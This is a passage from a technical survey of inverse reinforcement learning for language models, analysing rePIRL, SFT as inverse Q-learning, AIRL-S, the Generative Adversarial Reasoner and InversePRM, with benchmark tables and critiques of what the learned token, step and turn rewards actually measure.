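Wu and colleagues present rePIRL as the method with the fewest assumptions, since it needs expert responses but no step labels, preference pairs or access to the expert itself. Their main experiments also need a program that checks final answers. They use it to drop problems that are too easy or too hard (accuracy above 0.8 or below 0.2) and to sort the learner's responses. Correct responses join the expert data, and only failed ones remain as learner data. The policy's reward is mostly the checker's result, with the learned reward added at a ratio of 1 to 0.05 or 1 to 0.1.

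The sorting puts the learner's own style under both labels, which makes style a less reliable way to tell the labels apart and correctness a more reliable one. But it also makes the PRM partly an outcome model. When Wu and colleagues left the correct responses out of the expert data, the smaller model's average math score fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same score it got when trained on the checker alone.

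They took 7,000 problems each from math and coding, with four solutions per problem by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. These are average scores in percent on five math and two coding benchmarks, with one deterministic answer per problem:

| Training | Math, 3B | Code, 3B | Math, 4B | Code, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT on the expert's solutions | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
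| Checker only (RLOO) | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. PRIME learns an implicit token reward from outcomes, without an expert.

Some of these gains are fragile. In math, the 3B model trained with rePIRL leads the one trained with RLOO by 1.8 points in the main table, though Wu and colleagues' text gives 2.8. On AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems, rePIRL solved three and RLOO one, and the two extra problems account for 1.3 of the 1.8 points. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem instead, rePIRL's math lead over the better of RLOO and PRIME was 0.7 points for the 3B model and 1.0 for the 4B model. The coding gains over RLOO are larger, at 3.6 and 4.3 points, but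 Wu and colleagues don't report a 16-response check for them.

None of the ablations changes the unit of discrimination, so the results can't show whether token rewards helped. The closest ablation compares policy-gradient methods. Adding the learned reward improved the smaller model's math average by about 2.4 points with PPO, 1.9 with GRPO and 1.8 with RLOO. PPO, which estimates a separate baseline for each token, gained the most but still had the lowest average. The published algorithm computes a process score for every rollout before the RLOO step, and RLOO in its usual form gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage. If the code works this way, the policy update doesn't use the differences between token rewards.

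Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller policy on the PRM's reward alone. It gained 13.6 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reaching about 59.6%, compared with 63.6% for RLOO with the checker. A fresh 4B model trained with a frozen PRM did about as well as one trained with the checker. Choosing among sampled AIME answers by average token reward beat a majority vote. The PRM is evidently useful for ranking responses, although the checker had helped to train it in at least some of these tests. These results don't establish whether the PRM gives low rewards to the tokens responsible for errors.

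### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

The second source of token rewards needs no discriminator. Suppose an agent maximizes its reward plus an entropy bonus. Let Q(s, a) be the most it can expect from then on if it writes token a after prefix s, and define V(s) as log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). The optimal policy is then

$$\log \pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

A language model already has this form. Its logits, the raw scores it computes for each possible next token, serve as Q, and converting them to log-probabilities subtracts V. Without discounting, the reward they imply is Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}).

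Inverse Q-learning (IQ-Learn) looks for a Q under which the expert's behavior earns a high implied reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, take its objective without any penalty on the size of the reward:

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_0)\Big].$$

Adding and subtracting V(s_t) turns each term of the sum into log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}). The values cancel between neighboring tokens, except for V(s_0), which the objective subtracts, and the value of the finished text, which is zero by definition. This leaves the sum of the log-probabilities of the expert's tokens, which is the SFT objective. SFT is therefore a special case of inverse Q-learning.

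The derivation is correct, but SFT, like rePIRL's objective, doesn't determine how the total reward is divided among the tokens. Adding a constant c to every logit after some prefix changes neither the probabilities nor the SFT loss. But it raises V at that prefix by c, raises the implied reward of the next token by c, and lowers that of the previous token by c.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most the policy's error divided by μ, where μ measures how strongly the objective penalizes large rewards. But the equivalence with SFT holds when there is no such penalty. In that case μ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

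### Training on the recovered reward

Li and colleagues avoid estimating V. If the reward is simply log π_SFT, the sum from token t onward differs from the sum of the underlying rewards by V(s_t). This depends only on the prefix, so it drops out of the expected policy gradient as any baseline does. A different problem remains. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the learner can improve its total by stopping early. They therefore subtract the log-probability from a reference model, a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

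$$\hat r_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more likely. The learner starts from the SFT model and generates responses. The trainer then weights each token's update by the sum of the rewards from that token onward.

It is odd that this improves on SFT, because the SFT model is already the optimal policy for the reward log π_SFT with the full entropy bonus. Any improvement has to come from weakening that bonus, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, or from the reference model, which makes training continue in the direction SFT was already going. Li and colleagues found gains over SFT at several sampling temperatures, which suggests that concentration isn't the only cause.

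They trained four base models on 100,000 demonstrations and had GPT-4o compare the results with plain SFT. They also tested a version with the same reward that delivers the total at the last token. The table gives win rates against the SFT model in percent, on three sets of instructions:

| Base model | Credit | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | per token | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
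| | at the end | 57.9 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | per token | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| | at the end | 55.9 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B | per token | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| | at the end | 46.6 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | per token | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 |
| | at the end | 65.6 | 58.0 | 64.5 |

Per-token credit scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by an average of about 12 points on Mistral and 2 points on the other three models. Li and colleagues attribute the large gap on Mistral to a base model that underfits the demonstrations. The comparison is a clean test of the unit of credit because the scores are the same, and in theory it isolates variance. A token can't affect the rewards of earlier tokens, so including those rewards adds noise to the update but doesn't change its expected direction. If the token rewards vary independently, leaving out the earlier ones halves the average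 variance of the sums.

On the other three base models, the reference model mattered more than the timing. Without the reference model, AlpacaEval win rates fell to between 44.5% and 50.6%, so the extra training either didn't help or made the models worse. Putting V back into the reward also lowered every score, as expected if SFT never determined V.

### An earlier version that constrains the values

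A year before, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had derived a more general loss for each expert token:

$$\lambda\big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2 - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The expression inside the square is the implied reward. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary SFT. With λ above zero, shifting reward from one token to its neighbor changes the loss, so V is no longer arbitrary. The method can train on the expert's text alone, whereas GAIL, whose discriminator scores each token, also needs fresh samples. For a small model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL.

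The gains were modest. On English-to-German translation, the score for overlap with reference translations rose from 32.3 to between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on λ. Accuracy on grade-school math problems also improved, and the outputs were more varied. GAIL was harder to train. A language model can end its own response, so negative rewards can train it to stop immediately, and with positive rewards it often wrote up to the maximum length. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start GAIL from an SFT checkpoint, and found it very hard to stabilize on PaLM 2, the more recent of their two model families.

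Training on the learner's own samples added little to accuracy. The paper suggests that this is because a text generator can't take back a token, and supports this with a toy maze. In the maze, training on the agent's own samples raised its success rate by over 11% when it could return from a wrong turn, and much less when it couldn't. A web agent is in between, since it can go back to an earlier page but its history still contains the mistake.

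### Credit for reasoning, or familiarity of wording

Token scores of this kind measure credit if, as the theory assumes, the expert picks each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage, Q − V. The expert's log-probabilities then reflect how much each token helps. But an expert's word choices can also reflect habit. Suppose the expert writes "medium" in its reasoning 95% of the time and "M" the other 5%. The log-probabilities differ by 2.94, compared with 2.08 for choosing the wrong size, so a reward based on them would penalize the harmless abbreviation more than the wrong size.

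SFT cannot distinguish between the two. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes the SFT loss as a policy-gradient loss in which every demonstrated token has the same coefficient, 1, so the word in a passing remark counts as much as the size in the tool call.

Li and colleagues offer one worked example as evidence of credit assignment. The problem involves overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate. They changed "5 × 1.2 × 10" in a correct solution to "5 × 2.2 × 10," and the reward dropped at the altered digit. But the rate of 1.2 had just appeared in the solution, so a model could assign the altered digit a low probability without doing any arithmetic. The final total also got a lower reward, even though the addition was correct given the earlier mistake.

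Wulfmeier and colleagues found that learned token rewards tracked similarity to the reference wording much better than correctness. They summed the rewards over each response and correlated the totals with task scores. The rank correlation was 0.64 with word overlap in summarization and 0.43 with overlap in translation, but only 0.17 with correct answers in math. For plain SFT likelihoods, all the correlations were close to zero. They suggest that correctness is harder to learn because it depends on only the final number. If so, agents may have the same problem, since their success often depends on just a few tokens too.

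Averaging makes such tokens even harder to detect. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) rates reasoning by how likely it makes the tokens of a reference answer, but only some of those tokens depend on the reasoning. The method gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies between reasoning attempts, which rePIRL's average does not do. This weighting tracked the relevant tokens much better than a plain average did, especially when they made up less than 10% of the answer.

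Subtracting a reference model doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length either. In *LaSeR* (2025), the running total of the log ratio between a trained model and its base model rose with length in all 32 solutions to one contest problem. This is expected because a model's log ratio to a reference, averaged over the model's own output, is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so their totals can be higher than those of correct ones. Li and colleagues' learner starts as the SFT model, so its average token reward also starts at or above zero. Their reference removes the incentive to stop early but may add one to keep writing, and a judge biased toward long answers wouldn't penalize the extra length.

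The form of the reward model may also matter. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares rewards computed from token probabilities with rewards from a separate output computed from the model's internal representation. Training the first kind can lower the reward of a response that means the same as a preferred one but uses different tokens. This suggests that rePIRL, which adds a separate output, should tolerate rewording better than Li and colleagues' log ratio. Neither group tested this by rewording a correct step and comparing its score with that of a wrong step in the expert's usual phrasing. They also did not compare the token scores with how often the learner succeeds when it continues from each point.

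## Scoring reasoning steps: AIRL-S and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner

A reasoning step is long enough to be right or wrong, unlike most single tokens. AIRL-S and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner each train a discriminator to score steps. Both work on math and coding problems with a single answer, so a step changes nothing outside the model. Both also reward the learner directly for correct final answers, so it is hard to tell how much the step scores add.

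### AIRL-S: correct answers in the expert's place

*Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies AIRL's formula to written reasoning. The state is the question plus the earlier steps, and the action is the current step. The reward for a step is again f − log π, where π is now the learner's probability of writing the whole step. The network f starts as a copy of the learner, with an output layer that produces one number instead of next-token probabilities.

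In the experiments, AIRL-S takes its expert data from the learner rather than an outside expert. The learner answers each question several times, a checker marks the final answers, and the responses with correct answers go into a buffer of expert data. The discriminator therefore separates the learner's successes from its current attempts, which include successes and failures.

This gives the score a new meaning. Suppose for simplicity that everything in the buffer came from the current learner, and let c be a partial solution to question q. By Bayes' rule,

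$$p_E(c) = p_L(c)\,\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid c)}{P(\text{correct}\mid q)},$$

$$\log\frac{p_E(c)}{p_L(c)} = \log P(\text{correct}\mid c) - \log P(\text{correct}\mid q).$$

A perfect discriminator's log-odds would measure how much the partial solution has raised or lowered the learner's chance of success. If the learner solves a question 40% of the time, a partial solution from which it would succeed 80% of the time scores +0.69, and one from which it would succeed 10% of the time scores −1.39. This comes much closer to crediting reasoning than a score for familiar wording does. But it still scores the whole prefix, so a sound step that follows a mistake gets a low reward.

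All the information in this score comes from the answer checker. A problem the learner always fails adds nothing to the buffer, whereas a real expert could show the learner how to solve it. The buffer also keeps responses from earlier in training. If the learner's style has changed since then, that difference separates the two classes, and the reward pushes the learner back toward its earlier style.

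### The probability of a whole step

In robot control the action is a short list of numbers, but here it is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 60-token step whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.7 has a probability of 0.7⁶⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Tokens in the step | Probability of the step | log π |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | −7.1 |
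| 60 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −21.4 |
| 120 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −42.8 |
| 600 | 10⁻⁹³ | −214.0 |

Working in logarithms avoids the tiny numbers. The harder problem is that f has to learn a target that depends on the step's length and wording. For a step that is equally common in both classes, the log-odds should be zero, so f must equal log π, which is −7.1 for the 20-token step and −42.8 for the 120-token one. Each extra token moves the target by 0.36, so two extra tokens outweigh a doubling of the learner's chance of success. One surprising word, with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.7, moves the target by 4.2.

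Since f starts as a copy of the learner, it probably has much of what it needs to estimate these probabilities. But it has to sum their logs with an error well below 1, and the correct sum changes as the learner trains. For example, if the average token probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8, log π for a 60-token step goes from −21.4 to −13.4.

Any part of the length effect that f misses rewards longer steps. If f picks up 95% of the effect, a 120-token step gets about 1.07 more than an equally good 60-token step. At the start of training, when a new output layer gives values near zero, the gap is 21.4. Jin and colleagues found that AIRL-S produced longer responses than training on outcomes alone, which they interpret as the model using more computation. A leftover reward for long steps could also make responses longer.

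An ordinary classifier doesn't have this problem, because it outputs the log-odds directly. Jin and colleagues cite AIRL's theory when they say that their PRM should carry over to other datasets and policies. But they don't split f into g and h, and AIRL's transfer guarantee fails anyway when the state is the full history. It is also unclear which score to reuse. The log-odds depend on the learner's own probabilities, while f alone tracks log π and so would rank short steps above long ones.

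### What AIRL-S adds to the outcome reward

The learner's objective mixes two parts:

$$\mathcal{J} = \lambda\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{AIRL}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}.$$

The AIRL part gives each step its own advantage, so the step is the unit of both discrimination and credit. The GRPO part computes a single advantage for the whole response, based on whether its final answer is correct. Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 questions, mostly in math, with eight responses per question.

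The model's average over eight math, science and coding benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 57.5, close to the 57.0 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2024. The gain was largest on 83 problems from the AMC, an American math competition, where accuracy rose from 33.7% to 59.0%, which accounts for 3.2 of the 8.6 points gained in the average.

The 8.6-point gain over the base model reflects both the step discriminator and the outcome training, since the base model had neither. A fairer comparison is with a run that sets λ to zero and changes nothing else, which leaves only GRPO on final answers. Accuracy on both the training and the validation questions was higher with the learned reward than without it. This supports adding the AIRL term, but not choosing steps as the unit, because Jin and colleagues never vary the unit and a discriminator of tokens or whole responses might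 have helped as much.

The closest test of the unit's effect is a comparison between AIRL-S and PRIME, which learns token rewards from outcomes. Starting from the same model and with the same settings, AIRL-S averaged 55.3 on three math benchmarks and PRIME 50.2. AIME 2024 accounts for 3.3 points of the 5.1-point gap, with AIRL-S solving eight of the 30 problems and PRIME five. Besides the unit, the methods differ in how they compute the reward. PRIME uses the token probabilities of two language models, whereas AIRL-S trains a network with a separate output for the score.

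Jin and colleagues also compare AIRL-S with s1.1-7B, which was trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and averaged 42.2. This is weak evidence on whether adversarial training works better than SFT, because s1.1-7B was trained on only about 1,000 examples.

### Step scores in search

After training, the discriminator can also help choose among answers. In best-of-N sampling, the learner generates N complete solutions. AIRL-S gives each solution the score of its worst step, adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

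Taking the minimum scores a solution by its weakest point. With prefix scores, this penalizes a solution that goes wrong even if it later recovers. The sum is meant to work as a weighted vote, but that requires positive scores, and log-odds can be negative. Ten solutions at −0.5 each sum to −5 and would lose to a single solution at −2. Summing the probabilities D instead would avoid this.

The AIRL-S scores worked better than those of three other PRMs for choosing among 64 solutions per problem from each of four language models. The average lead was 2.4 points over Math-Shepherd's PRM, which learned from labeled steps, and 1.4 over EurusPRM-Stage2, which learned token rewards from outcomes. The third PRM was built on Llama 3.1 8B and also learned from labeled steps. So a PRM can do well without step labels. It is unclear whether the adversarial training caused the improvement, since the AIRL-S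 network started from a different base model than the other PRMs and trained on different questions.

Best-of-N doesn't need step scores. On MATH-500, using the last step's score worked about as well as using the minimum step score. The last step's score depends on the entire solution, so it is effectively a score for the whole response. Pooling the solutions that agree on an answer mattered more, since picking the single best-scoring solution gave the worst results.

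Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search are better tests because they have to rank unfinished solutions. Beam search extends several partial solutions by one step each and keeps the most promising. Tree search also estimates how well each branch will turn out. Guided by the AIRL-S scores, both beat a majority vote over the same number of solutions on AMC and MATH-500, and tree search gained the most. The scores must therefore contain some information about partial solutions, which a search can't get from the outcome of a finished response.

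### The Generative Adversarial Reasoner

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, December 2025) instead uses a language model as its discriminator. The model scores slices of reasoning much longer than a line, writing out a verdict on each.

The trainer makes slices by splitting the reasoning at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore," then merging neighboring pieces until a new thought clearly begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. A 320-token slice would cover more than four of the shopping agent's five turns. A long solution to a math problem yields tens of slices.

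The discriminator is prompted to assess whether the reasoning is "reasonable, rigorous, and accurate" by giving a very brief analysis, then YES or NO, then an explanation. The trainer cuts the output off at 128 tokens, which usually removes some of the explanation but keeps the verdict. This cutoff reduced training time from 43 hours to 19 without lowering accuracy. Training on final answers alone took 16 hours.

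YES counts as 1 and NO as 0, and the mean over the slices is the response's slice score. The learner's reward is this mean, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. The slice is the unit of discrimination, but GRPO assigns credit to the whole response, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over slices dilutes local credit.

The slice score has the most influence when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. Suppose four attempts have slice scores of 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84. If all four answers are correct, the answer reward is the same for each and cancels out, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If only the first two answers are correct, the advantages are 1.04, 0.96, −0.96 and −1.04, almost the same as with answer rewards alone. When every attempt in a group fails, outcome rewards alone provide no learning signal, but slice scores can still rank the attempts.

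### A question about quality, with labels for source

The discriminator trains along with the learner, on two rewards. The first, with weight 1, is the standard adversarial objective, with reference slices as the expert data. The second, with weight 0.5, is the alignment reward, which measures how well the discriminator's verdicts on the learner's slices agree with the correctness of the learner's final answer. The reference slices presumably come from the DeepSeek-R1 solutions included with the training problems.

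Neither reward depends on whether a slice is sound. If a slice of valid algebra comes from a solution that ends in the right answer, the adversarial reward favors NO because the learner wrote the slice, while the alignment reward favors YES because the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, both rewards favor NO, even though the algebra is valid.

The discriminator's scores reflect soundness mostly because of how it was trained before the adversarial stage. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on verdicts by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, about slices of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, with equal numbers of YES and NO, so it begins as a PRM trained on labeled steps.

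The learners were small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so their writing already resembled R1's, which should leave fewer source shortcuts than usual. Liu and colleagues also used style as the target. They trained a discriminator to tell the reasoning of Google's Gemini from DeepSeek-R1's, then rewarded a learner with it. Human experts compared slices of the learner's reasoning with slices of Gemini's. They identified Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% after it, where guessing would give 50%. The learner had never trained on Gemini's text, so a slice discriminator can evidently teach a learner another model's style, whether or not the designer wants that.

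### Dividing up the gain

With a 7-billion-parameter learner and a discriminator of 1.5 billion, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. A learner built on Llama, with 8 billion parameters in both roles, went from 43.7% to 53.7%. Gains on easier benchmarks were smaller, such as half a point on MATH-500 for the 7B model, which already scored 94.3%. For that model, Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

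| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final answers only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a fixed, untuned critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a fixed slice discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Discriminator trained on the alignment reward | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Discriminator trained on the adversarial reward | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Discriminator trained on both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The outcome reward accounts for 2.3 of the 7.3 points gained on AIME 2024. The fixed slice discriminator, trained on o4-mini's verdicts but not adversarially, adds another 2.3. Training the discriminator alongside the learner adds the remaining 2.7, of which 1.6 come from the adversarial reward alone. On AIME 2025, the three contributions are 2.7, 1.3 and 2.3 points.

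Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Each score averages 30 attempts at each of 30 problems, so sampling error alone can be as large as 1.6 points, and the attempts come from only three training runs. The rows from the fixed slice discriminator down are in the same order on both contests, which is some evidence that their order isn't due to chance.

The fixed slice discriminator improves on the untuned critic, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to grading slices instead of whole solutions. But the discriminator was also fine-tuned on o4-mini's verdicts, which could explain the improvement just as well.

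A separate experiment removed the outcome reward. The learner stopped after three slices, without reaching an answer, and its only reward was the discriminator's verdict on those slices. It scored 57.7% on AIME 2024 after six hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours of training that rewarded only final answers. The 1.4-point difference may be noise, but the 3.7-point gain over the untrained model can't come from rewarding final answers. Verdicts on slices can therefore train a learner on their own, though the result is partly due to o4-mini's labels.

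### How long a slice should be

The best evidence about the unit itself comes from changing the slice length while keeping the rest of the method. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Slice length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160 | 57.4 |
| 320 | 61.3 |
| 480 | 61.5 |
| 560 | 61.4 |
| 800 | 61.0 |
| 960 | 59.3 |
| 1,120 | 56.5 |
| 1,440 | 56.8 |

The length hardly matters between 320 and 800 tokens. At 1,120 tokens and above, the discriminator adds almost nothing to the 56.3% from final answers alone. The outcome reward is the same in every row, so it can't explain the pattern. The experiment doesn't test whole solutions, which can run to thousands of tokens, but the trend gives no reason to expect them to do better with this discriminator.

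Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results at both extremes of slice length to unbalanced verdicts. Short slices seldom contain an explicit error and long ones nearly always do, so most slices get the same verdict. A source classifier doesn't have this problem, since a balanced set of reference and learner slices stays balanced at any length. The best length in this table is therefore the best for judging soundness, but not necessarily for classifying source.

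Balance can't fully explain the results, however. Suppose errors occur at a steady rate and half of all 440-token slices contain one. Then about 22% of 160-token slices contain an error and about 28% of 800-token slices don't, so the verdicts are about equally unbalanced. Yet the 800-token slices did 3.6 points better than the 160-token ones. Missing context may be part of the reason, because in the paper's formulas the discriminator sees only the slice, and a 160-token slice may refer to quantities that the learner defined earlier. AIRL-S avoids this problem because its network takes in all the earlier steps, but it also receives all the evidence in those steps about who wrote the text.

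### When the formatting changes

The boundaries between reasoning steps depend on how the learner formats its output, which training can change. The boundary of an agent's turn is more stable because the environment responds when the tool call is complete.

In one experiment with the Generative Adversarial Reasoner, cutting the text into fixed-length windows, regardless of where a thought begins, lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 61.3% to 58.7%. The slices would be much like those windows if the learner stopped using line breaks and words like "Therefore," since each slice would then run up to the token limit. If the learner began a new thought every sentence or two, slices could become too short to judge, although Liu and colleagues say that their length limits prevent both extremes. Having a language model choose the boundaries would reduce the dependence on particular words and line breaks,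 but it barely changed accuracy (61.6%) and raised training time from 19 hours to 35.

AIRL-S is more exposed, because its formula includes the probability of each step. Jin and colleagues don't say how they divide a response into steps. Suppose a blank line marks the boundary, and the learner stops leaving blank lines. Ten steps of 60 tokens then become one step of 600, and the f that would make the log-odds zero falls from −21.4 to −214. If f adjusts slowly, the merged step gets a very large reward even though the reasoning hasn't changed. Splitting steps has the reverse effect. If f still gives −21.4 for a step of 30 tokens, whose log π is −10.7, the reward is −10.7 however good the step is. Even after f has adjusted, the merged response gets only one score, so the step discriminator now scores the whole trajectory.

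## Scoring agent turns: InversePRM in a text household

ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, typically ones like heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent issues commands such as "go to shelf 1," reads what it finds there, and fails if it hasn't finished within 30 actions. At the start it doesn't know where the mug is. A model solving a math problem can extend its solution in several directions and compare them, as AIRL-S does in its tree search, but this agent can't know what is in a drawer before opening it.

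Choudhury introduced InversePRM in February 2025 and tested it on this game. The method discriminates between turns, each made up of a written reason and a command. It learns from expert demonstrations and the learner's own attempts, without a reward for completing the task. Unusually, its discriminator learns a value for the turn and everything that follows it, instead of a reward for the turn alone.

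### From one-step rewards to long-run values

Going to the microwave only pays off if the agent then heats the mug there. To choose well, the learner needs the total reward from a turn to the end of the attempt, which is the turn's value:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here s′ is the history after the environment's reply, a′ is the turn that the current learner would take next, and γ discounts the future. Normally the trainer would learn r first, estimate Q from many fresh attempts, and start again whenever r changed. Choudhury rearranges the equation instead:

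$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Any function Q implies a reward in this way, so the trainer can learn Q directly. Using the implied reward as the log-odds, with one sampled a′ in place of the average, gives the discriminator

$$D = \sigma\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If the value is zero after the attempt ends, the sum of these differences, each discounted back to the start, equals the first turn's value because all the later values cancel. The classifier gets labels only for single transitions, but Q has to account for the total.

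The inverse Q-learning view of SFT uses a similar identity, with V(s′) in place of the next turn's Q. In SFT, the model can compute V by summing over its vocabulary, but it can't sum over all possible turns, so InversePRM samples one.

Because the same learner samples a′ for both classes, the ideal log-odds don't depend on a′. But Q(s′, a′) has to depend on a′ to rank turns. The classifier can't fully meet both requirements, and variation in value among the learner's likely next turns adds to its loss. This may shrink the differences that the policy update needs, though Choudhury doesn't measure the effect.

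### Three stages, repeated

1. The current learner attempts tasks, and its transitions join a pool that also holds those of every earlier version. For each transition, the expert's included, the trainer has the current learner write a new next turn a′.
2. The PRM, which computes Q, trains to separate the expert's transitions (D⁺) from the pool (D⁻).
3. The policy trains to produce turns with a high Q while staying close to the previous policy.

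The loss in the second stage is ordinary binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log \sigma(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a'))\big)\big].$$

(Choudhury prints a plus sign before the second term, which would train the classifier to mistake the learner for the expert and is presumably a slip.)

Relabeling the next turns makes Q describe what happens when the current learner continues the task. Without it, the expert's transitions would contain the expert's next turn, so Q would partly reflect the expert's later behavior. The wording of that turn would also reveal that the transition came from the expert.

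For the third stage, Choudhury used online direct preference optimization (online DPO). The learner generates two turns from the same history, the PRM scores both, and the update makes the turn with the higher Q more likely relative to the other. All the tokens in a turn share one comparison, so the turn is also the unit of credit. The policy has to stay close to its predecessor because the PRM was trained on the predecessor's attempts and is less accurate on attempts that differ from them.

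### One transition with a mug

Suppose the expert is holding the mug and goes to the microwave. Given the history after that move, the current learner would next heat the mug. Let γ be 0.9, and let the PRM currently give Q(s, a) = 2.0 for going to the microwave and Q(s′, a′) = 1.5 for heating the mug. The log-odds are 2.0 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65, so D is 0.66. The correct label is 1, so the error is 0.34. A gradient step raises Q(s, a) in proportion to 0.34 and lowers Q(s′, a′) in proportion to 0.31. The expert's next transition, in which it heats the mug, pushes Q(s′, a′) back up.

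Now suppose a weaker learner would put the mug down as soon as it reached the microwave, and that this turn has a value of 0.2. If the log-odds for the expert's transition stay at 0.65, Q(s, a) for going to the microwave settles at 0.65 + 0.18 = 0.83 instead of 2.0, because this learner doesn't use the microwave once it gets there.

### Earlier learners and the length of an attempt

Choudhury keeps the old transitions because a discriminator trained only against the latest learner could stop penalizing a mistake once the learner had dropped it, and the mistake could then return. But with the old transitions in the pool, the log-odds compare the expert with a mixture of past and current learners. Suppose that from some history the expert and the current learner both search the drawers one by one 20% of the time, while the first learner did so 80% of the time. If the pool draws equally on the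 two learners, its rate is 50%, and the log-odds for this choice are log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, even though the current learner already matches the expert. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same dependence for whole responses, where the best reward compares the teacher with whatever distribution supplies the negative examples.

Like any score based on the full history, the log-odds for a transition also include evidence from earlier turns. Q adds up the log-odds of every remaining turn, so when the trainer compares two turns from the same history, that evidence cancels fully only if both lead to attempts of the same length. Anything that shifts all the log-odds by a constant therefore encourages the learner to take more turns if the constant is positive, or fewer if it is negative.

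Unequal class sizes can cause such a shift. Choudhury used 10,000 expert trajectories and 10,000 from the learner. On the test games, the starting learner averaged 14.9 actions and the expert 11.9. If the training data have the same ratio and the trainer samples transitions in proportion, there are 25% more learner transitions than expert ones, and every log-odds score drops by 0.22. Without discounting, ten extra turns then lower the total score by 2.2, slightly more than picking the wrong size did in the shopping example.

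In ALFWorld, a preference for short attempts is mostly harmless, because the game ends only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of actions. Under the same preference, a shopping agent could end its attempt early by buying the wrong jacket.

### Results in ALFWorld

The learner was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had already gone through SFT. The expert was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Choudhury and Sodhi had trained with corrections from GPT-4o in *Better than Your Teacher* (2024). Choudhury ran two iterations of InversePRM and compared it with SFT on the same 10,000 demonstrations.

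He also compared it with AgentPRM, his method for learning from outcomes. AgentPRM estimates a turn's value from how often the attempts that pass through it succeed, and in this comparison it used 70,000 of the learner's own attempts and no demonstrations. (The same name belongs to a different method in *AgentPRM* (2025).) The percentages correspond to 134 test games of a kind that the training set didn't contain:

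| Policy | Success (%) | Games solved | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting learner | 64.9 | 87 | 14.9 |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 63.4 | 85 | 13.9 |
| InversePRM, iteration 1 | 82.8 | 111 | 13.1 |
| InversePRM, iteration 2 | 86.6 | 116 | 12.5 |
| AgentPRM, iteration 1 | 73.9 | 99 | 14.0 |
| AgentPRM, iteration 2 | 85.8 | 115 | 12.6 |
| Expert | 91.0 | 122 | 11.9 |

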